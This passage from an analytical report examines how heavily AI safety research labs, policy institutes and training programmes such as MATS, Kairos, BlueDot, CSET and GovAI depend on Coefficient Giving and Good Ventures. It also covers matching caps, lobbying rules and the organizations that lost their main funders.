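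Moskovitz provided at most 75% of the combined money from the fundraiser and the two large gifts. If the second gift was also $10 million, his share was 43%. It isn't clear whether Coefficient Giving's staff advised him on his gift, so MIRI may depend heavily on Moskovitz without depending on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* (2026) can't settle the question, because it covers the year before his gift.

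Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers don't share. It launched in May 2023 with eight people. Manifund says Open Philanthropy and SFF gave it about $2 million before Manifund's regrantors added $335,000. Manifund doesn't say how much of the $2 million came from each funder, so Open Philanthropy could have supplied up to 86% of the combined total.

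Apollo now has around 40 people and has also received grants from the GTR Foundation. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 through a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Money from selling shares can pay salaries as a grant can, but it doesn't count as income in a company's accounts, so even an exact dependence ratio could overstate how much Apollo relies on donations.

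There is also no reliable figure for the share of the Center for AI Safety's income that comes from Coefficient Giving. SFF awarded the center about $434,000 in 2025, but that award doesn't show who supplied the rest of its income.

### Why technical groups cost so much to rescue

Technical groups compete for staff with AI companies, whose safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. In 2024 Redwood paid its chief scientist about $315,000 and its chief executive about $272,000. METR's highest-paid employee earned about $244,000. Salaries, including executive pay, made up half of METR's spending.

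Barnes wrote in 2025 that METR's main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that rising pay at AI companies made it harder to raise enough money to pay them. METR's *Careers* now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. Resolution promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but says it won't match the shares that AI companies offer.

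Higher salaries make it harder for another donor to save an organization. A lab with 30 researchers earning $300,000 each needs $9 million a year for salaries. If it has to pay them $1 million each to keep them, it needs $30 million a year, excluding office and experiment costs.

Technical research groups also have to pay for computing, and they spend more on tokens and chip time as they do more of their research with AI. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026, and has encouraged its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets for computing and salaries. A group that loses funding can cut computing faster than staff, but its researchers may have little to do if they can't run experiments.

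Coefficient Giving's grants can outgrow other donors' ability to replace them. Redwood's spending in 2024 equaled 7% of what SFF gave that year. Redwood's new grant from Coefficient Giving provides at least $35 million a year, more than half of SFF's 2026 main round. SFF could have covered Redwood's 2024 budget without much trouble, but it could replace the new grant only by dropping many of its other grantees.

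AI companies could afford these budgets, but groups that judge their products may have to refuse the money. A pooled fund can make the link between a company and a recipient less direct. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs one called the Alignment Project, which includes company money. The fund had reached £27 million when UK AISI announced the first 60 recipients. If they shared all of it, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. That could pay for a project, but not for a lab as large as Redwood plans to become.

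### University labs

University researchers can use smaller grants more easily than organizations like Redwood can, because the university may already pay the professor and provide the building. Ohio State University reports that Schmidt Sciences gave one of its researchers $92,364 to study the safety of language models while they are running. That would cover less than four months of the salary Redwood paid its chief scientist in 2024. Schmidt Sciences also offered larger grants, of $300,000 to $1 million per project, in a 2026 call for work on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in models.

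Some funding is open only to universities. For example, only US universities could apply in the second round of the US government's AI Forge programme. One of the programme's $1.5 million awards would cover the salaries of about five senior researchers for a year at Redwood's pay levels, whereas a professor could spend much of it on students and equipment.

A lab inside a university can still depend on one donor. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $775,000 for its InterACT Lab. It gave another $59,400 for the lab through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Calculating what share of the lab's funding these grants provided would require the lab's budget. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding the lab, researchers on temporary contracts might lose their jobs even if the professor kept theirs.

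Other grants can also be slow to arrive. Schmidt Sciences closed its calls for research on trustworthy AI and interpretability in May 2026 and planned to choose the winners that summer. By 1 November it had announced none, according to Manifund. A professor with a permanent salary can wait, but an independent group needs enough savings to pay its staff in the meantime.

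## How dependent are governance and policy organizations?

Coefficient Giving has provided much of the funding for three well-known AI policy groups. It supplied roughly 60% to 92% of the gifts to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) between 2019 and 2025. Its 2025 grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) equaled about half of what GovAI spent that year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service got at least 40% of its grant money from Coefficient Giving between 2022 and 2024.

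| Group | Latest income or spending | Known money from Coefficient Giving | Other named funders | Dependence ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | At least $105M in gifts since 2019 | At least $97M | Hewlett Foundation, Google.org, Craig Falls and 26 others | About 60–92% since 2019 | Moderate |
| GovAI | $11.9M spent in 2025 | $6.2M in 2025 | SFF, Longview, individuals | About 52% of 2025 spending | Moderate |
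| Horizon Institute | $30.1M in grants, 2022–2024 | $11.9M | Packard Foundation, smaller foundations, unnamed donors | 40–98% | Strong for the minimum, weak for the maximum |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Not established | $11.5M over two years | Not established | No ratio | Weak |
| Institute for Law & AI | Not established | Not established | Astralis, for its EU team | No ratio | Weak |
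| Simon Institute | Not established | Not established | Astralis | No ratio | Weak |

### CSET

CSET began in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, listed in the funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. About two years later, Open Philanthropy added $42 million, bringing the center's total funding for 2019–2025 to more than $100 million. CSET described Open Philanthropy as its main funder. The Hewlett Foundation, another early supporter, gave CSET $5 million over five years for research on AI and cybersecurity.

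CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is the only one that gave $10 million or more. Six donors gave between $1 million and $10 million, and 23 gave less. The list seems to cover several years of giving, because Hewlett is in the $1 million to $10 million group although its 2025 gift was under $1 million. If so, the other 29 donors gave between $7.9 million and $66 million in total, and Open Philanthropy's $97 million made up between 60% and 92% of the total from all donors. The true share is probably well above 60%, because a share that low would require all six of the next-largest donors to have given almost $10 million each.

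CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges 13 donors for gifts made that year, and Coefficient Giving isn't among them. Measured by those gifts, CSET's dependence on Coefficient Giving would be zero. But Open Philanthropy's last large grant was supposed to sustain CSET through 2025, so the center may still have been spending it. The 13 gifts came to at least $2.4 million, while Open Philanthropy's two grants averaged about $14 million a year. To keep spending at that rate, CSET would need either a renewal or several other large donors.

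### GovAI

GovAI researches AI policy and runs fellowships in London and Washington. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report lists Coefficient Giving, SFF and Longview as funders but doesn't give amounts.

Grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures equaled about 54% of GovAI's spending across 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $3.5 million, a little under 60% of spending. In February 2025, it listed two grants worth $3.4 million together, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million. Together, the three grants equal 52% of GovAI's spending that year.

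These are shares of spending, not income, and they could be too high if part of the money was for 2026, or too low if GovAI received other Coefficient Giving grants later in 2025. SFF's 2025 recommendation, even with its entire matching pledge, equaled only 6% of GovAI's spending. The remaining $5 million or so must have come from Longview, individuals, savings or other Coefficient Giving grants. GovAI has completed an audit of its 2024 accounts, which could help show how dependent it is if they include the largest donor's share.

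### Horizon and smaller groups

Horizon helps scientists and engineers move into US public service. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave $100,000, together 40% of the total.

Another $17.7 million came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, including National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. The original donors are unknown. Coefficient Giving also makes some grants through donor-advised funds, so its share could be as high as 98%. The grants' stated purposes don't identify the donors. The largest grant in 2024, for $7.5 million, is labeled "health".

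Horizon's annual figures are even less useful because Good Ventures' one large grant fell in 2023. Good Ventures supplied 99% of the recorded grants that year and none in 2024.

Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists a Coefficient Giving grant of $11.5 million over two years to the institute, a think tank that works on standards, computing power and international agreements. The grant averages about $5.8 million a year, so the institute would need at least that much annually from other sources to keep Coefficient Giving's share of its funding to half or less.

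The Safe AI Forum organizes meetings between scientists from different countries. Open Philanthropy gave it two grants totaling $1.17 million, according to *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. Open Philanthropy gave 72% of the combined total, but the forum may have other funders.

### Programmes inside larger institutions

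CSET depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, although losing the money would have little effect on Georgetown University, which CSET is part of. Open Philanthropy's two grants averaged $13.9 million a year, which would be 1.4% of Georgetown's income even if the university took in only $1 billion a year. The grants provided at least 60% of the gifts to CSET, which had more than 50 full-time staff when it announced the second one. CSET relies on funders outside the university, so its staff couldn't assume that Georgetown would pay them if the grants ended.

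Open Philanthropy has funded similar programmes elsewhere. It listed $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford and $240,597 for work on AI chip export controls at the Institute for Security and Technology.

Think tanks can show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* lists a 2021 grant of $101,187 over 18 months, or about $67,000 a year, for a working group on military AI. If the group had no other funding, its dependence ratio was 100%. But the grant would have paid for only about one junior analyst, and the think tank could easily have survived without it.

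Coefficient Giving has also supported research at RAND and the Center for a New American Security on protecting models and building controls into AI chips. RAND's AI work has at least one other large source of money, the Audacious Project, whose donors presumably gave RAND about $21 million for the testing project it shares with METR. One RAND project could therefore depend entirely on Coefficient Giving while another receives nothing from it.

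### Why the source of the money matters more in policy

A donor's identity doesn't affect how well a technical safety tool works, but it can affect whether a policy proposal persuades officials, some of whom may distrust the donor's politics or suspect a foreign or commercial interest. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-center groups therefore benefit from recognizably right-of-center donors, and groups working on European policy from European donors. A group may need a particular kind of donor even if Good Ventures is willing to fund its whole budget.

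Officials have good reason to ask who funds these groups. Former CSET staff have worked for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. GovAI's director of policy and research was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI has also lent staff to Britain's technology ministry and advises AI companies on their safety policies.

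Finding other donors can create a different conflict of interest. CSET has received money from Google.org, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Scale AI, all of which have a commercial interest in AI policy. A policymaker who worries about Moskovitz's influence might worry more about Google's. Google.org was one of two donors that gave CSET $1 million or more in 2025.

Astralis has stricter rules. According to Manifund, it takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. Manifund also says that no single donor dominates Astralis's pool. This makes Astralis a useful funder for groups that work on international or European rules, such as the Simon Institute and the Institute for Law & AI's EU team. But it can't accept gifts from Anthropic employees who became rich when the company went public.

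Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures give away their shares in AI companies by default so that neither profits from the policies their grantees propose. Giving away the shares doesn't address objections to Moskovitz's political views.

### How caps on one funder's share create a match

How much Good Ventures money an outside dollar can release depends on where a grantee sets its cap on any one funder's share. If other donors give O and the cap is c, Good Ventures can give at most:

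G = O × c/(1 − c)

Suppose a group has $3 million from other donors and Good Ventures is willing to give as much as the cap allows.

| | 50% cap | 40% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors | $3M | $3M |
| Good Ventures | $3M | $2M |
| Total budget | $6M | $5M |
| Extra Good Ventures money per new outside dollar | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Outside money needed for a $6M budget | $3.0M | $3.6M |

A 50% cap on Coefficient Giving's share of a group's budget gives the dollar-for-dollar match that Coefficient Giving describes. A 40% cap makes the group less dependent, but it also makes the match smaller and requires the group to raise more from other donors. If the group loses $1 million from those donors, its budget falls by $2 million under the 50% cap and about $1.67 million under the 40% cap.

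There is no match if Good Ventures doesn't want to give more, or if its contribution is already below the cap. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, which are easier to rely on because donors don't have to guess whether the cap is limiting the grant.

Coefficient Giving also says that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The match can explain only part of this. At a 50% cap, each outside dollar given to a group brings in another from Good Ventures, which could have spent it on something else. If the group achieves v times as much per dollar as that alternative, the net gain from the outside dollar is 2v − 1. When v is 1, the gain is 1, so the match adds nothing. For the outside dollar to be twice as cost-effective, v has to be 1.5, and for it to be five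 times as cost-effective, v has to be 3. At a 40% cap, those values of v rise to 1.6 and 3.4.

A cap on Good Ventures' share of a group's budget may also fail to make the group independent of Moskovitz. For example, a group with a $6 million budget might get $3 million from Good Ventures and $3 million from other donors, including $1 million that Moskovitz gave through SFF. The group would meet a 50% cap, but $4 million of its budget, or 67%, would come from him and Tuna.

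### Limits on lobbying

US tax law is another reason one funder's money can't always replace another's. A private foundation such as Good Ventures can't earmark a grant for lobbying, which broadly means trying to influence specific legislation. It can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, and it can fund a project that includes lobbying if the grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. For example, it can give up to $900,000 to a $1 million project that includes $100,000 of lobbying.

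Charities also face limits on lobbying. Under the spending test that many choose, a charity can spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a cap of $1 million in total. A charity that spends $10 million a year could therefore spend up to $650,000 on lobbying. A social welfare organization, a different type of nonprofit, can lobby without this limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

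The limits matter little to a research centre like CSET, which says it doesn't lobby for specific actions, but much more to a group that exists to get a law passed. Such a group may need donors who can pay for lobbying directly, even if Good Ventures is willing to fund its research.

### The dispute over conservative groups

In an online discussion in late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. The staff member said that the boundaries were fuzzy and that Good Ventures did fund groups that worked with Republicans, including Horizon. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center groups to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them. The staff member thought there was a shortage of promising projects rather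 than money.

One critic replied that Good Ventures' reluctance still did serious damage. The critic argued that other donors rejected most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so people who wanted to work with conservatives were less likely to get funding and had less reason to start new groups. The critic also suspected that Open Philanthropy's staff knew few of the people who could do this work, partly because of its earlier funding choices.

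The critic estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic credited Open Philanthropy with about $10 million a year of other donors' money through one pooled fund, and compared that with Good Ventures' total giving of about $600 million. Roughly three such funds would bring other donors' share to 5%. But much of the $600 million went to causes other than AI, and the critic conceded that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower in AI policy. The staff member said the 95% figure was wrong, including for the AI policy team, but didn't offer another number.

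Neither side's evidence settles whether projects or money were scarcer, because either shortage would result in few conservative grantees. A list of promising applications that every donor rejected would help, but funders rarely publish their rejections. Some money was available elsewhere. SFF gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, $189,000 in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. But that grant is too small to show that a large conservative policy group could have raised enough elsewhere.

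Another participant didn't object to Good Ventures' preferences but wanted it to be open about them, because if people knew it wouldn't fund a certain kind of work, some might take well-paid jobs and fund the work themselves. Coefficient Giving partly disclosed these preferences in October 2025, when it said publicly that some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures, but it didn't say where the boundary is.

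The two sides also disagreed about whether grantees could speak freely. The critic guessed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce a group's chance of a grant, but gave no example. The staff member replied to broader complaints about Open Philanthropy's influence that its grantees often disagreed with it and with each other, and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. Some had received money despite doubting that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The staff member also shared examples of grantees and employees criticizing AI companies. These examples are good evidence that grantees could criticize the AI industry, but they don't show whether a group could safely criticize its main donor.

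A large grant from one donor can also give researchers more freedom. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said its funding let researchers choose the most important topics instead of working towards short-term project deliverables. That argument is strongest early in a long grant, because as the money runs out, the center has to care more about what its main funder thinks, unless it has found other funders who could replace it.

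## How dependent are training, community and regranting organizations?

The largest training groups rely on Coefficient Giving about as heavily as the research labs do. It directed 96% of the cash donations MATS received in 2025. It is giving $50 million to Kairos, which trains researchers and supports university groups. It has also supplied at least 40% of the money BlueDot Impact has raised. The Long-Term Future Fund, a regrantor, got most of its money from other donors, but it closed in August 2026.

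| Group | Latest income or budget | Known money from Coefficient Giving | Other named funders | Dependence ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $20.9M in cash gifts in 2025 | $20.0M in 2025 | SFF, Cooperative AI Foundation, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 96% in 2025, 65–89% in 2024 | Strong |
| Kairos | $25M a year from its newest grant | $50M over two years | None with a known amount | Probably above 80% | Moderate |
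| BlueDot Impact | $71M raised in total | At least $28.5M | None with a known amount | At least 40% of all money raised | Moderate for the minimum |
| 80,000 Hours | £30.9M in gifts by May 2024 | Over £20M by 2026 | Laidir Foundation, an anonymous donor | No exact ratio | Moderate |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Not established | Most of its funding up to 2021 | Not established | No current ratio | Weak |
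| Lightcone Infrastructure | Not established | $7.5M in 2022 and 2023 | Not established | No ratio | Weak |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $7.4M in 2022 | $2.9M in 2022 | Mostly individual donors | 39% in 2022 | Moderate |

### MATS

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the date, amount and source of the cash gifts MATS received, so MATS's ratio is the most reliable in the table. In 2025, $4.6 million came directly from the Good Ventures Foundation, and another $15.5 million came from Coefficient Giving through two charities that manage donor-advised funds. Counting only the gifts on the foundation's tax return would give a ratio of 22% instead of 96%.

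In 2024, 65% of gifts to MATS came from Open Philanthropy. Another $1.5 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was MATS's fiscal sponsor until that year. Open Philanthropy had given the initiative $2.64 million to support MATS, so much of the $1.5 million was probably Open Philanthropy's money too. Counting the full $1.5 million raises Open Philanthropy's share to 89%.

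MATS earns almost nothing from fees. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, lists MATS's 2024 revenue as $6.31 million, only $60,000 more than the total of the gifts on MATS's own list.

While raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that the programme supported 100 fellows twice a year and that each additional fellow cost $40,800. All the other donors together gave about $880,000 in 2025, enough for 21 fellows at that price. MATS had $3.4 million in net assets at the end of 2024, not enough to cover one group of 100.

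### Kairos

Kairos started in mid-2024 and had only three employees in January 2026. Open Philanthropy had earlier granted it $886,285 to advise and train the organizers of AI safety groups, and the new grant provides 28 times that amount each year.

Kairos's announcement (2026) mentions no other donor. Coefficient Giving's share would fall below 80% only if other funders gave more than $12.5 million over the two years. That is more than twice the $5.2 million that Manifund (2026) reports as its entire regranting budget since 2023.

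Most of the grant will probably go to programmes rather than salaries. Kairos plans to have 18 employees by the end of 2026. Even if all of them earned $270,000, the highest base salary it advertises, their salaries would total $4.9 million a year, a fifth of the grant. Kairos runs SPAR, a research training programme that expects to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, and Pathfinder, which funds and mentors more than 100 organizers of university groups. Those student groups are therefore indirectly exposed to changes in Coefficient Giving's funding.

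Coefficient Giving influences strategy as well as providing money. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its own new plans, which include an incubator, more workshops and a shared database of job candidates. A donor who replaced Coefficient Giving would have to like a plan that Coefficient Giving helped design, or ask Kairos to change it.

### BlueDot Impact

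BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised a total of $71 million. The three-year, $25.6 million grant from 2025 is 36% of that. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* and *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* record grants of about $2.5 million and $389,000, which bring the minimum to 40%. Coefficient Giving's true share is probably higher, because BlueDot also had a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and received money with the career programme it took over in September 2026.

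That leaves up to $42.5 million from other donors or from further Coefficient Giving grants. BlueDot seems to have another large source of money. By 1 November 2026 it had given away $9.15 million, almost all of it that year, according to Manifund. One year of the $25.6 million grant is only $8.5 million, and BlueDot also has to pay for its courses and staff. It could be spending the grant early, but its expansion suggests it has more money. It grew from 6 to 20 people in six months, plans to reach about 50 within a year and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200.

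### 80,000 Hours and community groups

80,000 Hours gives free career advice and runs a job board. Its *Our donors* page shows that Coefficient Giving has donated over £20 million in total, at least ten times as much as the next largest donor, who gave between £1 million and £2 million.

The exact ratio is harder to work out because Coefficient Giving's total includes gifts made after May 2024, when 80,000 Hours had received about £30.9 million in donations. The low end of the range for Coefficient Giving's total, £20 million, would be 65% of that. Open Philanthropy lists $6.6 million in general support from October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025, together worth about £7 million. Subtracting these leaves at least £13 million, or 42%. Subtracting other gifts since May 2024 would lower that minimum further. The true share could also be much higher, because Coefficient Giving's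 total could be well above £20 million.

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and supports local groups. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the Centre's funding up to 2021, but that is poor evidence about its 2026 budget. Much of the Centre's work is also unrelated to AI.

Local groups have had very few other donors. In 2023, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum knew of at least four effective altruism groups with private donors and thought there were fewer than ten. The contributor estimated that these donors had given the groups $150,000 to $500,000 in total since 2015. In 2022 alone, effective altruism groups received $13.5 million from all sources.

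The group in Berlin was recruiting a paid community manager when FTX collapsed in late 2022. It had expected the Centre for Effective Altruism to pay the salary, but the centre decided that the money would be more useful in a country with fewer paid organizers. A former organizer believed that the centre had promised the funding, but the centre said it had never guaranteed the money. With little other funding to fall back on, the group cancelled the post and carried on with volunteers.

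Lightcone Infrastructure runs the online forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* lists two Open Philanthropy grants to Lightcone: $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023. Lightcone later lost its Good Ventures funding, so these grants indicate only its past dependence.

### Why other money is scarce

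Most people who enter these programmes are students or early in their careers, and few could pay what their places cost. Kairos's SPAR programme received 6,000 applications for its latest round. If everyone had still applied, a $50 application fee would have raised $300,000, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving gives Kairos in a year. But the fee would probably have deterred some of the people Kairos most wanted.

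Employers benefit from the training too. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programmes. If employers had paid a finder's fee of $30,000 for each of them, Kairos would have raised about $2.4 million, less than 5% of the new grant. Many of those employers also depend on Coefficient Giving, so part of the fees would still come from it indirectly.

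AI companies hire safety researchers and could afford to pay for training, but they have given MATS little. MATS's lists for 2024 to 2026 include computing credits and software from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worth an estimated $255,000 in total, about the cost of six fellows' places. Thinking Machines, another AI company, also gave credits, but MATS lists no value for them.

Outside donors also have trouble seeing what a training group has achieved. The chief executive of Apollo Research says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", but a donor who admires Apollo's work can give to Apollo directly and may never think of MATS. Kairos's count of 80 may also include people who would have found the same jobs without its help. Kairos thinks a large fraction of them would not have, because many had taken part only in its programmes.

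An Effective Altruism Forum contributor traced roughly $290 million to effective altruism's community and training groups between 2012 and mid-2023. Open Philanthropy's community growth team directed about 55% of it. There were other donors, but no comparable institution made this kind of grant year after year. The FTX Future Fund gave $43 million in 2022 and then collapsed.

Fees work better when the customers are donors. Lightcone Commons, the grant platform that Lightcone's head Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, charges funders an extra 5% of the amount they grant. It keeps 3% and pays the evaluators 2%. If its first round comes to $45 million, it would keep less than $1.35 million, because large funders pay a reduced rate and the Long-Term Future Fund pays nothing. That could support a small team, but part of it will come from Moskovitz, one of the customers.

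Small donors have also supported some field-building, though a fund with many donors can still depend on a few. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community projects, received $2.4 million in direct donations from 2017 to 2021, about 80% of it from three donors. In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 83.5% of the fund's money.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was the best test of whether a regrantor could raise most of its money from donors other than Open Philanthropy. It started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Even in 2022, when Open Philanthropy gave it about $2.9 million, 61% of its money came from other donors.

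The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than the fund's income suggests. Asya Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's staff two months later. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. Most of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund worked at organizations that got more than 70% of their budgets from Open Philanthropy. Some managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than the head of EA Funds or Open Philanthropy's grantmaker thought necessary.

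In August 2023 the two organizations began to separate. EA Funds hoped this would make small projects less reliant on one funder and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal planned to step down that October, and Zabel stopped meeting with the head of EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with the two-for-one match to give the fund time to find other supporters.

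At first, the match made the fund more dependent, since Open Philanthropy's two thirds of the matched money was well above the 39% it had supplied in 2022. EA Funds also expected to raise far less than it could use:

| Long-Term Future Fund | Six months from August 2023 |
|---|---|
| Money it wanted to give out | $6.0M |
| Expected from other donors | $0.72M |
| Expected match from Open Philanthropy | $1.44M |
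| Expected shortfall | $3.84M |

Open Philanthropy's match was limited to $3.5 million, so the fund needed $2.5 million from other donors to reach $6 million. That was about three and a half times what EA Funds expected from them. EA Funds overlooked the limit when it calculated that another $1.27 million in donations would close the gap. With that extra money, other donors would have given about $2 million and Open Philanthropy $3.5 million, leaving the fund $0.5 million short.

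The rules made this harder by excluding the biggest donors. Open Philanthropy would not match anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year or seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel said matching these donors could make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. The fund therefore had to raise most of the money from smaller donors, whose gifts had been declining for a year.

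The Long-Term Future Fund gave away around $5–6 million a year through 2024. In 2025 its public grants totaled only $1.2 million, and their number fell from at least 100 a year to 20. Any shortage of money after the separation can't fully explain why the fund gave so little or why it closed, because it still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it had given publicly in 2025.

EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives other reasons. Several funders were by then doing similar work, and the managers had other projects that they thought would achieve more. The fund also had friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed it, because grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics created legal and reputational risks for the centre. The outgoing head had begun to avoid some of these grants.

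The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. When several of the platform's funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If only Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund backed a project, he would pay 71% of its grant, based on their planned contributions of about $5 million and $2 million. Someone who had applied to the fund because it was independent of Open Philanthropy could therefore get most of their grant from Moskovitz.

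The other roughly $0.9 million went to the new Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and typically makes grants below $150,000. According to EA Funds, a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, but many institutional funders don't make grants that small. The seed money would pay for fewer than 40 grants of that size.

The new fund also has to earn donors' trust again. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to the public, had evaluated the old fund, but its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says it can't rely on that evaluation for a fund with a new team. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund as well, so small donors are losing two established ways to support this kind of work in the same year.

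### How career grants hide their source

Coefficient Giving used to make career grants itself, paying for things like a degree, an unpaid internship or a few months of independent study. In May 2026 BlueDot began helping to assess applications, though Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions. In September BlueDot took over the programme.

Suppose someone lives for six months on a $50,000 career grant and has no other income. The handover changes how dependent that person appears to be:

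| Source of the grant | Apparent dependence on Coefficient Giving | Dependence including indirect exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, before the handover | 100% | 100% |
| BlueDot, using money that came with the programme | 0% | 100% |
| BlueDot, using its general funds | 0% | At least 40% |

Coefficient Giving has provided at least 40% of all the funding in BlueDot's history. Coefficient Giving's share of a given grant could be higher or lower, depending on which money BlueDot used.

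BlueDot's staff now choose who receives its grants, so they may support someone whom Coefficient Giving would have turned down. But if Coefficient Giving stopped funding BlueDot, many of those grants could stop too. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* also told applicants that the old programme might reject promising people who could get equivalent support elsewhere. Recipients had to report any other income during the grant, and Coefficient Giving might then change the amount. A high dependence ratio among these recipients therefore partly reflects how Coefficient Giving chose them.

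Losing such a grant would not always end a career. Bryce Cai, who used one to move into AI safety and now works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, estimated that without it the move would have taken him several months longer. Cecil Abungu said he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD at Cambridge. Coefficient Giving chose both as success stories, so people who would have given up without a grant may be missing from its examples.

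A person can also rely on the same funder at several points in their career. Alexandra Souly took a BlueDot course while working at Microsoft, used an Open Philanthropy career grant to pay for a master's degree, and then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI before joining the UK AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy has also funded BlueDot and the center, but only the career grant went directly to her.

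## What happened to organizations that lost a main funder?

In the few cases with a public record, AI safety groups that lost a main funder usually shrank but survived. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue, lost two of its three biggest funders between 2022 and 2024 and continued on a much smaller budget. The Center for AI Policy did close in 2025, but that was because Open Philanthropy and several other funders had declined to fund it.

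| Organization | What happened | Dependence ratio | Notice | Reserves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Lost the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and Good Ventures by 2024 | Roughly two thirds for the two together | None from FTX, unclear from Good Ventures | About $200,000 in late 2024 | Cut its budget from $8M to $3M a year |
| Center for AI Safety | Received an exit grant from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | Not known | $1.9M exit grant | Not known | Still receiving grants in 2025 |
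| Center for AI Policy | Failed to win a grant from Open Philanthropy | 0% | Does not apply | About a month | Closed in 2025 |

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

By September 2022 the FTX Future Fund had promised about $160 million across all its causes. There is no public total of how much it paid. On 10 November its staff resigned and wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants", according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, so grantees had no time to prepare.

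The FTX fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety in 2022, 27% of the total from the four main funders. In 2023 the other three gave about $80 million, 32% less than all four had given in 2022. The total fell by more than FTX's share because Open Philanthropy also gave less, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) didn't quite make up the difference.

Grantees that already had their money were in trouble too. When an American company goes bankrupt, the people collecting money for its creditors can try to recover gifts it made in the previous two years, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. A charity with a year's grant in the bank could therefore be afraid to spend it.

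FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover $4.9 million from Lightcone and its former parent organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, according to a news report copied by Longterm Wiki. Court filings listed a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers worth $2.9 million. They also mentioned a further $1 million for a deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven. The estate called this money an unpaid loan.

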